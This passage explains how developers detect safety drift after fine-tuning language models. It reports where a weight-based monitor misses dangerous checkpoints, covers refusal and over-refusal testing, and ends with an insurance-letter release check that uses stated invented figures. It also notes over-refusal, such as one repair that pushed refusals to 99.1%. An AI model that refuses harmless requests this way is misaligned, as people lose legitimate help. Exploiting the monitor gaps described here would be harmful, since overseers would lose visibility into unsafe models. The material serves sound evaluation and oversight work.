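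The test may have been easier than the number of checkpoints suggests, because they came from only 36 runs, and all 12 runs that stayed safe used the same dataset of number sequences. Nghiem and colleagues therefore ran a stricter control with questions about extreme sports, training some models on dangerous answers and others on sensible answers to the same questions. Training on the sensible answers also caused considerable drift, up to 72% as much as the dangerous ones in one model. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, which is good evidence that it responds to more than the amount of training.

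The alarm rarely gives advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it came before the model crossed the 6% limit in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It is mainly a less compute-intensive way to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

Its performance also falls when conditions differ from those used for calibration:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | Missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints |
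| A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | Missed all of them; missed 16% after recalibration on that model |
| A model that was already misaligned | Failed to detect the problem, and recalibration did not make it reliable |
| Calibration without harmful advice or the extreme sports data | Missed 68% |

The choice of regression also affects the error rates. A linear model using the same seven scores missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

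These figures also don't measure how well the monitor detects a loss of refusals. Nghiem and colleagues excluded refusals when they calculated the share of misaligned answers, and most of their dangerous runs used deliberately bad advice. A developer who fine-tunes on harmless data would need to recalibrate the monitor against refusal rates.

### Testing the behaviour

A refusal test measures how many harmful requests a model declines. The fine-tuned model and the reference model should receive the same requests, with the system prompt and settings that users will encounter. Comparing their answers request by request shows which refusals have disappeared.

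A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a refusal test, so the model also needs an over-refusal test, which uses harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), one repair raised a model's average refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, above the original model's 78.1%. The refusal rate alone cannot show whether the repaired model is safer than the original or refuses too much.

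Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five subjects and averaged each model's refusal rates over seven benchmarks. The average fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Training on mathematics lowered it by at most 5.6 points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Training on code barely affected one Qwen model but lowered a small Llama model's average by 64.5 points. Each result comes from a single run, but differences this large are a strong reason to test every model instead of judging its safety by the subject of its training data.

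One benchmark isn't enough to check a model's safety. After medical training, the same Llama-3.1-8B model refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

An evaluation limited to the new task misses these losses because it contains no harmful requests. In one case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 medical consultations. Its accuracy on medical exam questions stayed the same, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. The task score can also improve as safety gets worse, since training that makes a model answer more readily may help with the task.

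General safety tests can also miss regressions in the area a model was fine-tuned for. In a second case study, a model trained on 1,035 loan decisions scored higher for decision quality, and its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending decisions, the share of answers that used attributes such as sex or religion as a justification rose from an already high 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts, with the count rising from 16 to 23.

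Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that examining a model's inputs and outputs cannot certify how it will behave after further updates, so a developer should repeat the behavioural tests after each update.

### A release check

Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes an open chat model to write letters about claims. It has already released one version and now has a new candidate, trained from the same reference checkpoint. The figures in this example are invented.

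| | Reference | Previous release | New candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight change | – | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Cosine with a danger direction | – | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Separation of harmful and harmless prompts | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Letters rated acceptable | 52% | 78% | 84% |
| Harmful requests refused, out of 400 | 376 | 368 | 164 |
| Alarming but harmless requests refused, out of 200 | 14 | 13 | 3 |

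1. **Verify the lineage.** The company confirms that the candidate came from the recorded reference checkpoint and that rounding has not hidden part of the update.
2. **Compute the distances.** The candidate has moved less than half as far as the previous release, and no layer stands out. This raises no alarm.
3. **Project the displacement onto safety-related directions.** Earlier harmless runs had cosines between 0.01 and 0.06 with the danger direction, so 0.05 isn't unusual.
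4. **Check the activations.** The model still separates harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the reference does. A developer with a calibrated trait monitor would run it here too.
5. **Run the behavioural tests, whatever the distances say.** The refusal rate has fallen from 94% to 41%. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so the fall is far too large to be noise. The candidate also refuses fewer harmless requests, which suggests that it has become more willing to answer everything. Its update may be small but concentrated in the few weights that refusal depends on. If steps 2 to 4 had raised an alarm and the model had passed these tests, the company should have added more prompts, especially ones about insurance fraud and discrimination.
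6. **Record the decision.** The company rejects the candidate, keeps the previous release and trains again with a lower learning rate and some safety examples in the data. The new model has to go through the whole check. The record includes the identity of both checkpoints, the training settings, every measurement, the test prompts and grading method, the limits set beforehand and the name of the person who made the decision.

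Seth and colleagues' software automates part of the last step. It releases a model only if the model meets set safety thresholds, and it keeps earlier versions so that a developer can revert to one. The company should also keep records of rejected models, because choosing a better warning threshold requires examples of runs that went wrong.
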